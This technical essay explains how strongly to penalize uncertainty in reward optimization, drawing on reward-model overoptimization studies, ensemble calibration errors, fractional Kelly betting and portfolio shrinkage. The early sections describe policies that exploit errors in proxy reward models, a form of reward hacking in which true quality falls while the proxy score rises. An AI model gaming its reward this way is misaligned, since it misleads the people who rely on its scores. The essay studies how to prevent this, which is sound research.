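# How strong to make pessimism in reward optimization when the uncertainty estimates are wrong

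## What has to be chosen, and why error bars are a weak guide

Reward optimization means changing a system's behaviour so that it scores higher on a numerical measure of success, the reward. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. In most of these uses, the number they optimize differs from what they want. A company that wants helpful answers cannot pay a person to judge each of the millions of answers that a training run produces, so it trains a second model to predict those judgements and optimizes the prediction. This prediction is called the proxy reward, and the quality the company wanted, which it can measure only rarely or at a cost, is called the true reward.

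Every proxy contains errors, and optimization tends to favour answers that benefit from them, because an answer can score well by being good or by having a score that is too high. A common defence is pessimism, which means acting on a reward lowered to allow for uncertainty. Someone has to choose the pessimism strength, the number that sets how far uncertainty lowers the reward. The obvious guide is the error bar, the stated standard deviation σ of the error in an estimate, but it is also an estimate and often a poor one.

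### Two ways to optimize a proxy

For language models, the usual proxy is a reward model. People mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and engineers fit a model whose scores reproduce those choices as closely as possible. They then optimize the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response.

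Best-of-N draws N responses from an unchanged policy, scores them and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy's weights step by step so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This process can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so engineers usually add a KL penalty, which is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained policy from a reference policy. The reference is normally the same model before reinforcement learning. The divergence is the average, over the trained policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two policies agree and is measured in nats. Researchers put best-of-N on the same scale with the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 3.2 nats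 for N = 64 and 10 nats for N = 60,000.

### Why the highest estimate disappoints

Choosing the option with the highest of several noisy estimates favors options whose values were overestimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options, each worth zero, whose estimates have independent, unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who chooses that option expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. The gap grows with the number of options, to about 2.0 for 30 options and 3.2 for 1,000.

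Real differences between the options reduce the expected disappointment, though by less than the original paper suggested. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in that paper's simulation. With true values one unit apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time but should still expect a disappointment of 0.54, not the 0.22 first published.

If all the estimates are equally unreliable, the curse makes the chosen response look better than it is but doesn't change the choice, because subtracting the same amount from every score preserves their order. The choice can go wrong when reliability differs. Suppose a pool holds one plain response, truly worth 1 and scored exactly, and 30 unusual responses, each worth 0 and scored with an error of standard deviation 1. An unusual response has the highest score more than 99% of the time. Subtracting each response's error bar from its score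 lowers that to 50%, and subtracting twice the error bar lowers it to 4%.

Subtracting two error bars works very well in the example so far. If there were one odd response instead of 30, and it was truly worth 3 but scored just as noisily, the same setting would throw away this much better response half the time.

### The rise and fall of true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a language model is optimized against a proxy reward. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and called its score "gold". They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on pairs of responses labeled by the gold model, then optimized against those proxies. The gold score first rose and later fell, while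 the proxy score kept rising. Overoptimization means optimizing the proxy so far that the true reward levels off or falls.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N, the gold score followed d(a − bd), where a sets the early gain and b the later damage, so the score peaks at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, it followed d(a − b log d). Both coefficients depended on the proxy's size and how much data it was trained on, so the safe amount of optimization differs between reward models.

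The optimizer's curse alone does not make true reward fall. Gao and colleagues pointed out that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed error, each extra point of proxy reward still brings a fraction of a point of true reward. That fraction is the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the proxy. The policy's true reward keeps falling short of what the proxy predicts, but it never declines. A decline requires other kinds of error, and *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) identifies which kinds cause it in best-of-N. Independent errors with heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, eventually bring the chosen response back to the quality of a random one. Errors that are largest on the worst responses can push it below random.

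Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in real reward models, using public pools of responses, and found them to be rare and confined to code generation. Those pools held only 32 responses per prompt, so a decline that begins with more responses would not show. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) went up to 512 responses with a small language model and an older reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then dropped to 71.5%. On a harder set of mixed reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

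The pattern also still appears in reinforcement learning. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, with a language model as judge checking answers against a list of criteria. They had a stronger judge grade the same policy every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises, but a bias that changes with the policy could.

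Collapse is not inevitable. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models under an ordinary KL penalty, and the gold score levelled off and stayed roughly level. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, so the proxy overstated progress, but the policies lost little of the gold reward they had gained. The drop from the peak gold score grew only in one exploratory run with a looser penalty.

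### Three settings for caution

Someone who wants more caution can increase one of three numbers. Two of them need an error bar, σ, which is commonly the disagreement among an ensemble of models trained to make the same estimate. The ensemble's average score is μ.

- A multiplier κ on the error bar replaces the reward by μ − κσ. It has no units, and κ = 2 means "subtract two error bars", as in the pool of odd responses.
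- A multiplier λ on the variance replaces the reward by μ − λσ². Doubling an error bar now quadruples the charge, and the right λ depends on the units of the reward.
- The KL coefficient β needs no σ. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference, on the assumption that the proxy is more reliable near familiar responses.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) gives the first two forms, and an engineer can combine either with a KL penalty. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) relate the settings by deriving λ = 1/(2β) as a default for normally distributed reward errors. They add that this default depends on trustworthy variances, and that a freely tuned λ may just be compensating for errors in σ.

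As the falling curves show, too little caution wastes computation at best, and at worst leaves a policy worse than one from earlier in the same run. The harm from too much caution is easier to miss because nothing visibly breaks. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that a KL penalty alone could prevent overoptimization in their setup, but only with its weight β at 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. When they added an ensemble penalty, a β of 0.01 was enough and the loss in performance was negligible.

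*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses one formula to account for both the improvement left unused when the KL limit is too tight for the data and the overoptimization risked when it is too loose. In its model, the best attainable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy, whichever is smaller. A hundred times more data therefore justifies only about 4.6 extra nats of KL divergence. The paper's experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, closely fitted the predicted dependence on data, but they used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses and did not train a policy.

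A sweep by Yu and colleagues shows how much the answer depends on the uncertainty signal. They mixed the reward with an uncertainty score, using a weight that ran from 0 (reward only) to 1 (uncertainty only), and recorded GSM8K accuracy at 512 responses. It rose from 71.2% at weight 0 to 81.0% at 0.8, then slipped to 79.8% at 1. When they swapped in a cruder uncertainty score, the best weight was again 0.8 but accuracy reached only 74.9%, and the best accuracy at any N went down as the weight went up. The same number on the dial bought much less, because the uncertainty behind it was worse. (That uncertainty alone beat the reward model alone also suggests that this reward model was not contributing a great deal.)

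### How error bars go wrong

Error bars are calibrated when they match the errors that occur. If errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of them should fall within one error bar and 95% within two. Error bars can fail this test in different ways, and the differences affect the choice of κ.

A scale error means that all error bars are too narrow or too wide by the same factor. In the pool with 30 worthless odd responses, halving the stated σ turns κ = 2 into an effective κ of 1, and the odd responses win half the time again. Doubling κ would correct this, but only if one knew the factor, which can be large. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a robot simulator built for offline reinforcement learning (learning a policy from fixed, logged data without trying actions in the environment). Only 4.6% of long-range errors fell within one error bar, although the error bars ranked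 the errors well.

In a ranking error, the less reliable estimates have the narrower error bars. For example, a driver makes a ranking error by allowing twenty minutes either way for the daily commute but only five for a mountain road they have never driven. Pessimism then lowers the reliable scores more than the unreliable ones, and raising κ makes this worse.

Shared error is harder to notice. Ensemble members that learn from the same data or start from the same pretrained model can agree closely and all be wrong in the same way. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits each member's error into a common part and an individual part. Averaging shrinks the individual parts but not the common part, while disagreement reflects only the individual parts. For example, if five members have a common error with standard deviation 1 and individual errors with standard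 deviation 0.5, their disagreement gives an error bar of about 0.45, but the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 1.02.

Adding more members will not reveal the error they share, and neither will a cleverer analysis of their scores. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every member's error, which leaves every score unchanged. Distinguishing higher quality from shared error therefore requires outside information, such as a trusted measurement, which is a costly observation of the true reward, or of something close to it, that was not used in training. The shared error can be large. It made up 58% of the error variance in *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of language models that simulate users.

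If κ = 2 is right for well-calibrated error bars, then it is too low when they are too narrow, harmful when they are badly ranked, and useless against an error that every ensemble member shares. A practitioner usually doesn't know which of these problems are present, or in what mixture, and has few trusted measurements to find out, so they have to choose κ without being able to trust σ. Gamblers face much the same problem when they size a bet on an edge they have only estimated, and many stake a fixed fraction of the theoretically best amount, which is known as fractional Kelly.

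## A first value from betting theory

A gambler who stakes everything on a favourable bet has the highest expected wealth, but a single loss leaves nothing to bet with. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed staking the share of current wealth that makes wealth grow fastest over a long run of bets. *Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) points out that the same share also minimizes the time needed to reach a distant wealth target. Few bettors stake that much. The best argument for staking only a fraction of Kelly's share, a practice called fractional Kelly, leads to a formula for how far to discount an uncertain estimate.

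### The stake that maximizes growth

Let μ be the average return on one unit staked, which bettors call the edge, and let σ² be the variance of that return. (In this setting σ describes how much the outcomes vary. It is not an error bar, and a gambler who knew μ exactly would still face it.) If the gambler stakes a share h of their wealth and the return is r, their wealth is multiplied by 1 + hr. Over many bets these factors multiply, so the growth rate is the average of log(1 + hr). When hr is small, log(1 + hr) is close to hr − h²r²/2. Averaging this, and treating μ² as negligible beside σ², gives

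g(h) = hμ − h²σ²/2.

The first term is the gain from staking more. The second is the drag from volatility, which arises because losses and gains of the same percentage don't cancel. For example, losing 20% and then gaining 20% leaves 96% of the original wealth. The slope of g is μ − hσ², which is zero at the full Kelly stake, h = μ/σ². The growth rate there is μ²/(2σ²).

The approximation works well for ordinary stocks. Rising and Wyner, in *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators* (2012), compared it with exact logarithmic growth for the S&P 500 companies that traded continuously from 1999 to 2010. The average discrepancy was about four millionths, excluding one retailer whose share price nearly quadrupled in a day.

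Suppose a volatile stock beats the safe rate of return by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 40%. The full Kelly stake is 0.10/0.16, or 62.5% of wealth, and it adds about 3.1% a year to growth. If the investor instead stakes c times that amount, so that h = cμ/σ², the formula gives an added growth rate of c(2 − c) times the maximum. Half Kelly therefore keeps 75% of the added growth, double Kelly keeps none, and anything beyond double loses money in the long run.

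An exact calculation for a coin gives nearly the same proportions. If a bet on the coin wins 60% of the time at even odds, the full Kelly stake is 20% of wealth, which makes wealth grow by 2.0% a flip. Staking 10% gives 1.5%, and staking 40% gives −0.2%.

The growth curve is quite flat near the top. Staking 80% or 120% of the right amount keeps 96% of the growth, so the stake doesn't have to be exact, but staking twice the right amount greatly reduces growth.

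### When the edge is only an estimate

Real bettors don't know μ, so they stake μ̂/σ², treating their estimate μ̂ as if it were the true value. This is the plug-in rule, and the loss it causes is called estimation risk.

Suppose the estimate is unbiased with error variance v, so that its error bar is √v. The bettor stakes a share c of the plug-in stake, and bets against the stock if the estimate is negative. Over the possible errors, μ̂ averages μ and μ̂² averages μ² + v, so the growth rate averages

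[cμ² − c²(μ² + v)/2] / σ².

Setting the slope to zero gives the best share:

c* = μ²/(μ² + v).

This share depends only on the ratio of the edge to its error bar. If they are equal, the best share is 0.5. If the edge is twice its error bar, the best share is 0.8, and if it is half its error bar, the best share is 0.2. With the best share, c*, the bettor's average growth is c* times what it would be if μ were known exactly.

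In the stock example, n years of returns give an error variance of σ²/n. After 16 years, the error bar on the 10% edge is 10%, and half Kelly is right. It takes 64 years of data to justify staking 0.8 of the plug-in amount. An investor with only four years of data has an error bar of 20% and should stake a fifth of the plug-in amount. Staking the full amount would shrink their wealth by about 9% a year on average, even though the stock is a good investment.

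In the quadratic formula, the best share is below one even though overestimating μ by two points loses exactly as much growth as underestimating it by two points. The result therefore doesn't depend on the usual explanation for betting less, which is that overbetting reduces growth more than underbetting does. *Never Go Full Kelly*, a forum post, gives this explanation, and it is true of proportional errors, as the comparison of half and double Kelly shows.

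Multiplying the estimate by a factor c between 0 and 1 reduces the variance of its noise from v to c²v but adds a bias whose square is (1 − c)²μ². Cutting the estimate by 10%, for example, removes 19% of the noise variance and adds a squared bias of only 1% of μ². Cutting further eventually stops helping, but some cut always helps if there is any noise.

Using the formula for c* is circular because it requires the unknown μ. Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, avoids this by considering a pool of possible strategies. If their true edges vary around zero with variance s², the best share is s²/(s² + v). This replaces the squared edge of the individual bet with the average squared edge in the pool, which a bettor may be able to estimate roughly even without knowing how good the individual bet is.

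Li also derives from this an upper limit that a trader can calculate before placing any bets. Fitting more parameters makes an estimate noisier, while the strength of the best plausible signal limits s². With d fitted parameters, n independent observations and a best plausible ratio q of edge to volatility per period, v/s² is at least d/(q²n) (with v and s² both measured in units of the return variance), so the best share is at most 1/(1 + d/(q²n)). For example, if a model has 10 parameters fitted to 4,000 trading days and q is at most 0.05 a day, the limit is half Kelly. Anyone who bets full Kelly on a raw estimate implicitly assumes that d/(q²n) is close to zero, which Li considers usually false.

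### Shrinking the stake and shrinking the estimate

Shrinkage is a statistical method for handling noisy estimates that pulls an estimate toward a safe default by a factor between zero and one. Rising and Wyner proved that the full Kelly stake on an estimate shrunk toward the safe rate of return is identical to a fractional Kelly stake on the raw estimate. With one asset, this follows from c × (μ̂/σ²) = (cμ̂)/σ². The same argument works with many assets because the holdings scale with the vector of estimated excess returns.

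Bettors had no agreed way to choose a fraction, and the equivalence lets them use statisticians' methods for choosing a shrinkage factor. Rising and Wyner chose the factor that minimizes the expected squared error of the estimate. For one asset this again gives μ²/(μ² + v), because the growth lost by betting on a wrong value of μ is the squared error divided by 2σ². With many assets, minimizing squared error and minimizing lost growth are different problems, and Kan and Zhou (2007) derived a formula for the many-asset case.

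Rising and Wyner then ran a simulation to test whether this explains why fractional Kelly does well in practice. In each of 1,000 trials, they picked 25 stocks at random and built two portfolios. One used shrunken estimates of the average returns, with the shrinkage factor estimated from the data, and ordinary sample estimates of the variances and covariances. The other used raw sample averages but the true variances and covariances. The first lost far less growth than the second, despite its worse information about risk. For this kind of data, then, most of the lost growth comes from errors in the estimated average returns. The simulation measured only growth, not how much an investor might also value smaller swings in wealth.

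Rising and Wyner warned that the equivalence is harder to make precise for gambling, where a bet can lose the whole stake and the quadratic approximation is less accurate. But for a simple win-or-lose bet, the equivalence is exact if the estimate moves toward the market's probability. Suppose a contract costs q and pays 1 if an event happens, and the bettor thinks the event has probability p. The full Kelly stake, as a fraction of the bettor's wealth, is (p − q)/(1 − q). Replacing p with a weighted average that puts weight c on p and 1 − c on q multiplies the stake by c. If the market's probability is 50%, a bettor who believes 60% would stake 20% of their wealth, and one who moves halfway to the market, to 55%, would stake 10%.

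*Never Go Full Kelly* uses this to interpret the fraction as a measure of how much the bettor's private information matters relative to what the market knows. Half Kelly fits a bettor who knows about as much as the market but knows different things. A third of Kelly fits someone whose private information is half as important as what the market knows. The right stake is zero for someone who knows only what the price already reflects.

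### What the betting experiments found

Baker and McHale, in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (2013), studied gamblers who estimate their probability of winning and put it into Kelly's formula. They showed that uncertainty about the probability calls for a smaller bet, and compared several ways of estimating how much to shrink it. In a simulation and on tennis betting data, the shrunken bets did better than unadjusted Kelly bets. Under other attitudes to risk, they found that uncertainty can increase some bets, so the direction of the correction depends on what the bettor is maximizing.

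Their work also supplies a rule of thumb, which *Never Go Full Kelly* gives as 1 − 1/(1 + SR²), where SR is the edge divided by its standard deviation. This equals μ²/(μ² + v) if the standard deviation is the error bar of the estimated edge. SR stands for Sharpe ratio, which normally means the edge divided by the volatility of returns. In the stock example with 16 years of data, using the volatility by mistake would give a share of 0.06 instead of 0.5.

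Suppose an even-money bet has an estimated 60% chance of winning, give or take 5 percentage points. The edge is 20% of the stake, with an error bar of 10 percentage points, so SR is 2 and the factor is 0.8. The bettor stakes 16% of their wealth instead of 20%. If the error bar on the probability were 10 points, the factor would be 0.5.

Han, Yu and Mathew (2019), in *Shrinkage estimation of Kelly portfolios*, also found that the plug-in rule for investments sets stakes too large on average, even if the estimated returns are unbiased. The rule divides by estimated variances, and dividing by a noisy number inflates the average result. They derived one estimator that removes this bias and another that shrinks the stakes to minimize the expected loss of growth. In simulations, the shrinkage estimator lost the least growth and the plug-in rule lost the most. Both new estimators also did better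 than the plug-in rule in an investment test on US stocks. Both amount to fractional Kelly, with a fraction that depends on the data.

*Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021), by Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues, is the broadest test on real bets. It used predictions for 2,700 Korean horse races, 16,000 American basketball games and 32,000 football matches. For each sport, they chose the Kelly fraction on one part of the data to maximize median final wealth, subject to a limit on bad outcomes. They then tested it on held-out data in 1,000 runs, each of which reshuffled the order and dropped a tenth of the games. A run counted as ruined if wealth ever fell below 0.01% of its starting value.

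| Sport | Predictions better than the odds? | Full Kelly: median final wealth | Full Kelly: runs ruined | Tuned fractional Kelly: median final wealth | Worst-case Kelly: median final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse racing | Yes | 4.11 | 0.6% | 3.39 | 2.97 |
| Basketball | No | 0.000009 | 100% | 2.4 | 1.39 |
| Football | No | 0.000000002 | 100% | 10.05 | 6.2 |

Starting wealth is 1 in every case. Tuned fractional Kelly was never ruined, and it made a profit in basketball and football, where full Kelly was always ruined. In horse racing, where the predictions were more accurate than the betting public's, its median final wealth was about 18% lower than full Kelly's, but it carried less risk.

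The last column shows a more pessimistic strategy, which assumes the least favourable probabilities within a set range of the estimates. It was the steadiest strategy but earned less than tuned fractional Kelly in every sport, and roughly 40% less in two of them. Uhrín and colleagues concluded that fractional Kelly suits ordinary purposes best if the fraction is tuned to the uncertainty of the problem, and they did not recommend half or any other universal fraction.

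*Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (Hubáček and Šír, 2020) explains how a bettor can profit with predictions worse than the bookmaker's. If the odds contain no margin for the bookmaker, a full Kelly bettor's growth rate equals the KL divergence of the market's probabilities from the truth minus the KL divergence of the bettor's own. Full Kelly therefore makes money only if the bettor's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's. A bettor who stakes less can profit with less accurate probabilities, as long as they are right often enough about whether the true probability is above or below the market's.

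In one of their examples, the true probability is 60%, the bookmaker's estimate is 50% and the bettor's is 90%. Under full Kelly, the bettor stakes 80% of their wealth, which then shrinks by about 25% per bet in the long run. Even half Kelly loses slightly. A quarter of the Kelly stake is 20%, which happens to be exactly the right stake for the true probability. Using a quarter corrects for the bettor's severe overconfidence here, but someone who knew only the 90% estimate could not have known to use that fraction.

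### Two reasons for betting less

Full Kelly betting produces large swings in wealth even when the probabilities are known exactly. With the 60% coin, three losses in a row remove about half of the bettor's wealth, and on average this first happens after about 24 flips. Many people would give up some growth to avoid that. Risk aversion and estimation error are separate reasons to bet less, but both lead to the same kind of rule.

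Economists measure dislike of risk with a number θ, called relative risk aversion, which is 1 for someone who only maximizes growth. Rising and Wyner showed that the best stake for someone with risk aversion θ is approximately 1/θ of the full Kelly stake, so it is about half Kelly when θ is 2. Hakobyan and Lototsky reach fractional Kelly in a similar way, by subtracting a penalty for the variance of growth. Suppose a coin is known to win 75% of the time at even odds, so the only uncertainty is how it will land. Full Kelly stakes 50% of wealth. With a penalty of one unit of growth per unit of variance, the best stake falls to about 20%, which keeps 62% of the growth and removes 86% of the variance.

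More data shrink the discount for estimation error but not the discount for risk aversion. The stock investor's discount for estimation error falls from 50% after 16 years of returns to 20% after 64, and it will keep falling. An investor who halves the stake because of a risk aversion of θ = 2 will still halve it after a thousand years. When both reasons apply, Li shows that the fractions of the stake they leave multiply, so with 16 years of data and θ = 2, the best stake is a quarter of the plug-in amount.

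Researchers disagree about whether fractional Kelly addresses short-term risk or estimation error. Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, treat it as the usual remedy for short-term risk and call estimation risk an open issue, which they propose to address by adding options to the portfolio. Rising and Wyner argue that fractional Kelly succeeds because it reduces estimation error, not because it reduces risk. Knowing how a bettor chose the fraction resolves part of the disagreement. A fraction calculated from μ² and v accounts for estimation error directly, while staking half because it feels comfortable does so only if the edge happens to be about as large as its error bar.

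### The case for full Kelly

A commenter called Abram makes a good objection to this at length under *Never Go Full Kelly*. Suppose a bettor who wants to maximize logarithmic growth has worked out that an event has a 60% probability. That figure already includes all the bettor's doubts about their model, so there seems to be no reason to count them again.

The mathematics supports the objection. For an even-money bet with stake f, the expected growth is p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f). This is linear in p, so averaging over any spread of beliefs about p gives the same answer as using the average belief. A bettor who thinks p is equally likely to be 50% or 70% should stake as much as one who is certain that it is 60%. On this view, someone who has updated properly should bet full Kelly on the posterior, their belief after taking all the evidence into account.

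The post's author replied that the two of them were averaging over different things. The author's calculation fixes the true probability and averages a bettor's results over estimates scattered around it, which leads to betting less than full Kelly. Abram's fixes the estimate and averages over the likely values of the true probability, which leads to full Kelly. Abram answered that only the second calculation fits a bettor's situation, because nobody placing a bet knows the true probability.

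Both calculations are correct, and they agree on the stake once it is clear whether the bettor is multiplying a raw estimate or one that has already been shrunk. Raw, unbiased estimates are subject to the optimizer's curse, and a proper update corrects for it. If true edges vary around zero with variance s² and the errors have variance v (both normally distributed), the posterior average is the raw estimate multiplied by s²/(s² + v). Full Kelly on that posterior is therefore the same bet as the best fraction of Kelly on the raw estimate.

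The author brought up a forecaster who says 50% before every match. Over many evenly balanced matches the forecaster is calibrated, since half of the predictions come true, but should not be betting at all. Abram attributed this to the other side knowing more, and said a proper update would take that into account. That seems right, but it means the objection needs more than good calibration over all events. The forecasts also have to be calibrated when the bettor disagrees with the price, because the bettor bets only then. A record of past forecasts can look excellent overall even if the forecasts were overconfident in those cases.

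Abram agreed that full Kelly seems too aggressive in some sense and wasn't defending it as a habit. Abram objected to citing parameter uncertainty as the reason to bet less, because the probability already included that uncertainty.

### Counting one uncertainty twice

In practice, one person may shrink the estimate and another may later shrink the stake for the same reason. Li warns traders about this mistake. Many prediction methods shrink their outputs during fitting, so a cautious trader who then bets half Kelly may be correcting for an error that is no longer there.

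In the stock example with 16 years of data, the raw estimate is typically around 10% and the shrunken one is half that, 5%. Full Kelly on 5% gives the correct stake, 31%. Halving that stake to 16% loses a quarter of the attainable growth. In general, applying the factor c* twice keeps a share c*(2 − c*) of the best attainable growth, which is 96% when c* is 0.8 but only 36% when it is 0.2. Applying it twice therefore loses the most growth when the estimate is noisiest, which is also when people are most tempted to add more caution.

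If the fitting method has already shrunk the estimate partway, it needs only the rest of the correction. For example, if the right factor is 0.5 and the method has already multiplied the estimate by 0.8, the remaining factor is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. A separate discount for dislike of risk can still be applied, because it serves a different purpose.

### What wrong error bars cost

So far the bettor has known v. If the stated error bars are wrong, the bettor calculates the wrong share and loses growth along the same curve as before, where staking r times the best stake keeps r(2 − r) of the best attainable growth. The bettor uses v/4 in place of v if the error bars are half their true width, and 4v if they are twice their true width. The table gives the fraction of the best attainable growth that remains when the bettor knows μ² and is wrong only about v. It also includes two bettors who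 ignore the error bars, one always staking full Kelly and the other half Kelly.

| μ²/v | Years of data in the stock example | Best share c* | Error bars half the true width | Error bars twice the true width | Always full Kelly | Always half Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4 | 0.2 | −125% | 50% | −1,500% | −125% |
| 1 | 16 | 0.5 | 64% | 64% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 64 | 0.8 | 97% | 86% | 94% | 86% |

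With a weak signal, a bettor whose error bars are too narrow stakes two and a half times the right amount and loses money on a bet that should have made some. A bettor whose error bars are too wide still gets half of the available gain. With a strong signal, the bettor with the narrow error bars does better than the one with the wide ones, and even ignoring the uncertainty altogether reduces the gain by only 6%.

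If the error bars are too narrow by a factor k, the share of growth lost is the square of (k² − 1)/(k²μ²/v + 1). If they are too wide by the same factor, it is the square of (k² − 1)/(μ²/v + k²). The denominators are equal exactly when μ² = v, so the two mistakes then lose the same share of growth for any k. Too little caution is the worse mistake only when the true edge is smaller than its error bar.

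In the worst cases, however, error bars that are too narrow do more harm than error bars that are too wide. Someone with extremely wide error bars bets almost nothing, so they lose at most all of the growth they could have had. With extremely narrow error bars and a weak signal, the loss has no such limit, as the −1,500% shows. The stock example has the same asymmetry. Error bars half the true width cost the investor with four years of data 1.4 percentage points of growth a year, while error bars twice the true width cost the investor with 64 years about 0.35 points.

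Doubling every error bar "to be safe" therefore protects a bettor when the edge is smaller than the error in its estimate, but steadily reduces returns otherwise. Before deciding which way to err, the bettor needs at least a rough idea of how large the edge is compared with that error.

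## Correcting the first value when its inputs are estimated

To compare an edge with the error in its estimate, a bettor needs to know the edge's true size, but usually has to estimate it from the same noisy returns that made the first estimate unreliable. The right amount of caution is therefore uncertain too. Portfolio researchers have calculated the loss this second error causes and tried several ways to reduce it.

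### What the plug-in rule loses

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz proposed choosing investments by the mean and variance of their returns. In the usual version, an investor maximizes utility, which is a portfolio's average return minus γ/2 times its variance. Returns here mean what an asset earns above the safe rate, and γ is the investor's risk aversion. (The betting formulas above wrote risk aversion as θ, but portfolio researchers use θ for something else.) A utility of 0.2% a month means that the portfolio is worth as much to the investor as an extra 0.2% a month without risk. When γ is 1, utility is the quadratic formula that gives the full Kelly stake.

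With N risky assets that have average returns μ and covariance matrix Σ, the best holdings are Σ⁻¹μ/γ, with the rest of the money in the safe asset. Their utility is θ²/(2γ), where θ is the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) of the best mix of risky assets, and θ² = μ′Σ⁻¹μ. The plug-in rule computes the holdings by replacing μ and Σ with sample averages and covariances from T months of data.

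*Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty* (Kan and Zhou, 2005 manuscript, published 2007) derives the exact expected loss from this when returns are normally distributed and independent from month to month. If the investor knows Σ and estimates only the average returns, the expected loss is N/(2γT). It grows with the number of assets because each adds another average to estimate. It doesn't depend on how good the assets are, so if θ² is below N/T, the investor would do better to hold no risky assets.

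Estimating Σ makes the holdings too large on average, as with Kelly stakes, here by a factor of T/(T − N − 2). It also magnifies the errors in the average returns. With N = 10 assets, T = 120 months and θ = 0.2 a month, errors in the average returns alone would reduce utility by 208% of the amount available to someone who knew the true values, and errors in Σ alone would reduce it by 14%. Together they would reduce it by 298%, more than their sum, because the two kinds of error interact.

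For an investor with γ = 3, that means a utility of about −1.3% a month instead of 0.67%. Kan and Zhou found that this investor needs at least 296 months of data, almost 25 years, before the plug-in rule beats holding no risky assets.

### The best scale, which nobody can calculate

As with fractional Kelly, the simplest repair is to hold a fraction c of the plug-in amounts. Kan and Zhou derived the fraction that gives the highest expected utility:

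c* = [(T − N − 1)(T − N − 4) / (T(T − 2))] × [θ² / (θ² + N/T)].

The left factor corrects for estimating the covariances and depends only on N and T. The right factor corrects for estimating the average returns, and for a single asset it reduces to the share μ²/(μ² + v) from betting. In the example the factors are 0.82 and 0.32, so c* is about 0.26. Holding 26% of the plug-in amounts gives an average utility of 0.20% a month, which is 29% of what full knowledge would give.

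Like the best share in betting, c* depends on an unknown true value, here θ². Estimating θ² by its sample value gives a number that is much too high on average, because the sample value is the squared Sharpe ratio of whichever mix looked best in the data. This is the optimizer's curse. Over 120 months, even ten worthless assets would have an average sample value of 0.093. In the example, the sample value averages about 0.137, while the true θ² is 0.04.

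Putting 0.137 into the formula gives a scale of 0.51, nearly twice c*. Utility falls from its peak along the same curve as a Kelly bettor's growth, so an investor who corrected for estimation error with the right formula and the natural estimate would get only about 16% of the attainable gain.

### Substitutes for the unknown Sharpe ratio

Since the bias in the sample value is known, an investor can subtract it. If θ̂² is the sample value, then [(T − N − 2)θ̂² − N]/T is correct on average. In the example it turns 0.137 into 0.04. But the corrected estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.055, larger than the quantity it estimates, and it is negative in roughly a quarter of samples. Kan and Zhou instead used an adjusted estimate that is nearly the same when the sample value is large but never goes below zero.

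An investor may also be able to use general knowledge of markets to set an upper bound on θ and put that in the formula. If the bound is correct, the resulting scale is always better than the covariance factor alone. Without that factor, the formula gives exactly the ceiling that Li derived for traders. The table shows how several bounds and the other choices perform in the example.

| How the investor sets the scale | Scale c | Average utility, % a month |
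|---|---|---|
| True θ = 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| θ assumed to be 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Upper bound of 0.3 on θ | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Average sample value of θ² | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Upper bound of 0.4 on θ | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Upper bound of 1 on θ | 0.75 | −0.47 |
| Covariance factor only | 0.82 | −0.65 |
| Plug-in rule | 1 | −1.32 |

A bound has to be fairly tight to be useful. Kan and Zhou suggested that a monthly θ² of at most 1 seems reasonable, but here that bound still leads to a loss. A bound of twice the true θ eliminates the gain, while mistakenly assuming that θ is half its true value keeps 55% of it. Kan and Zhou left bounds out of their later comparisons because the results would depend on the bound they picked.

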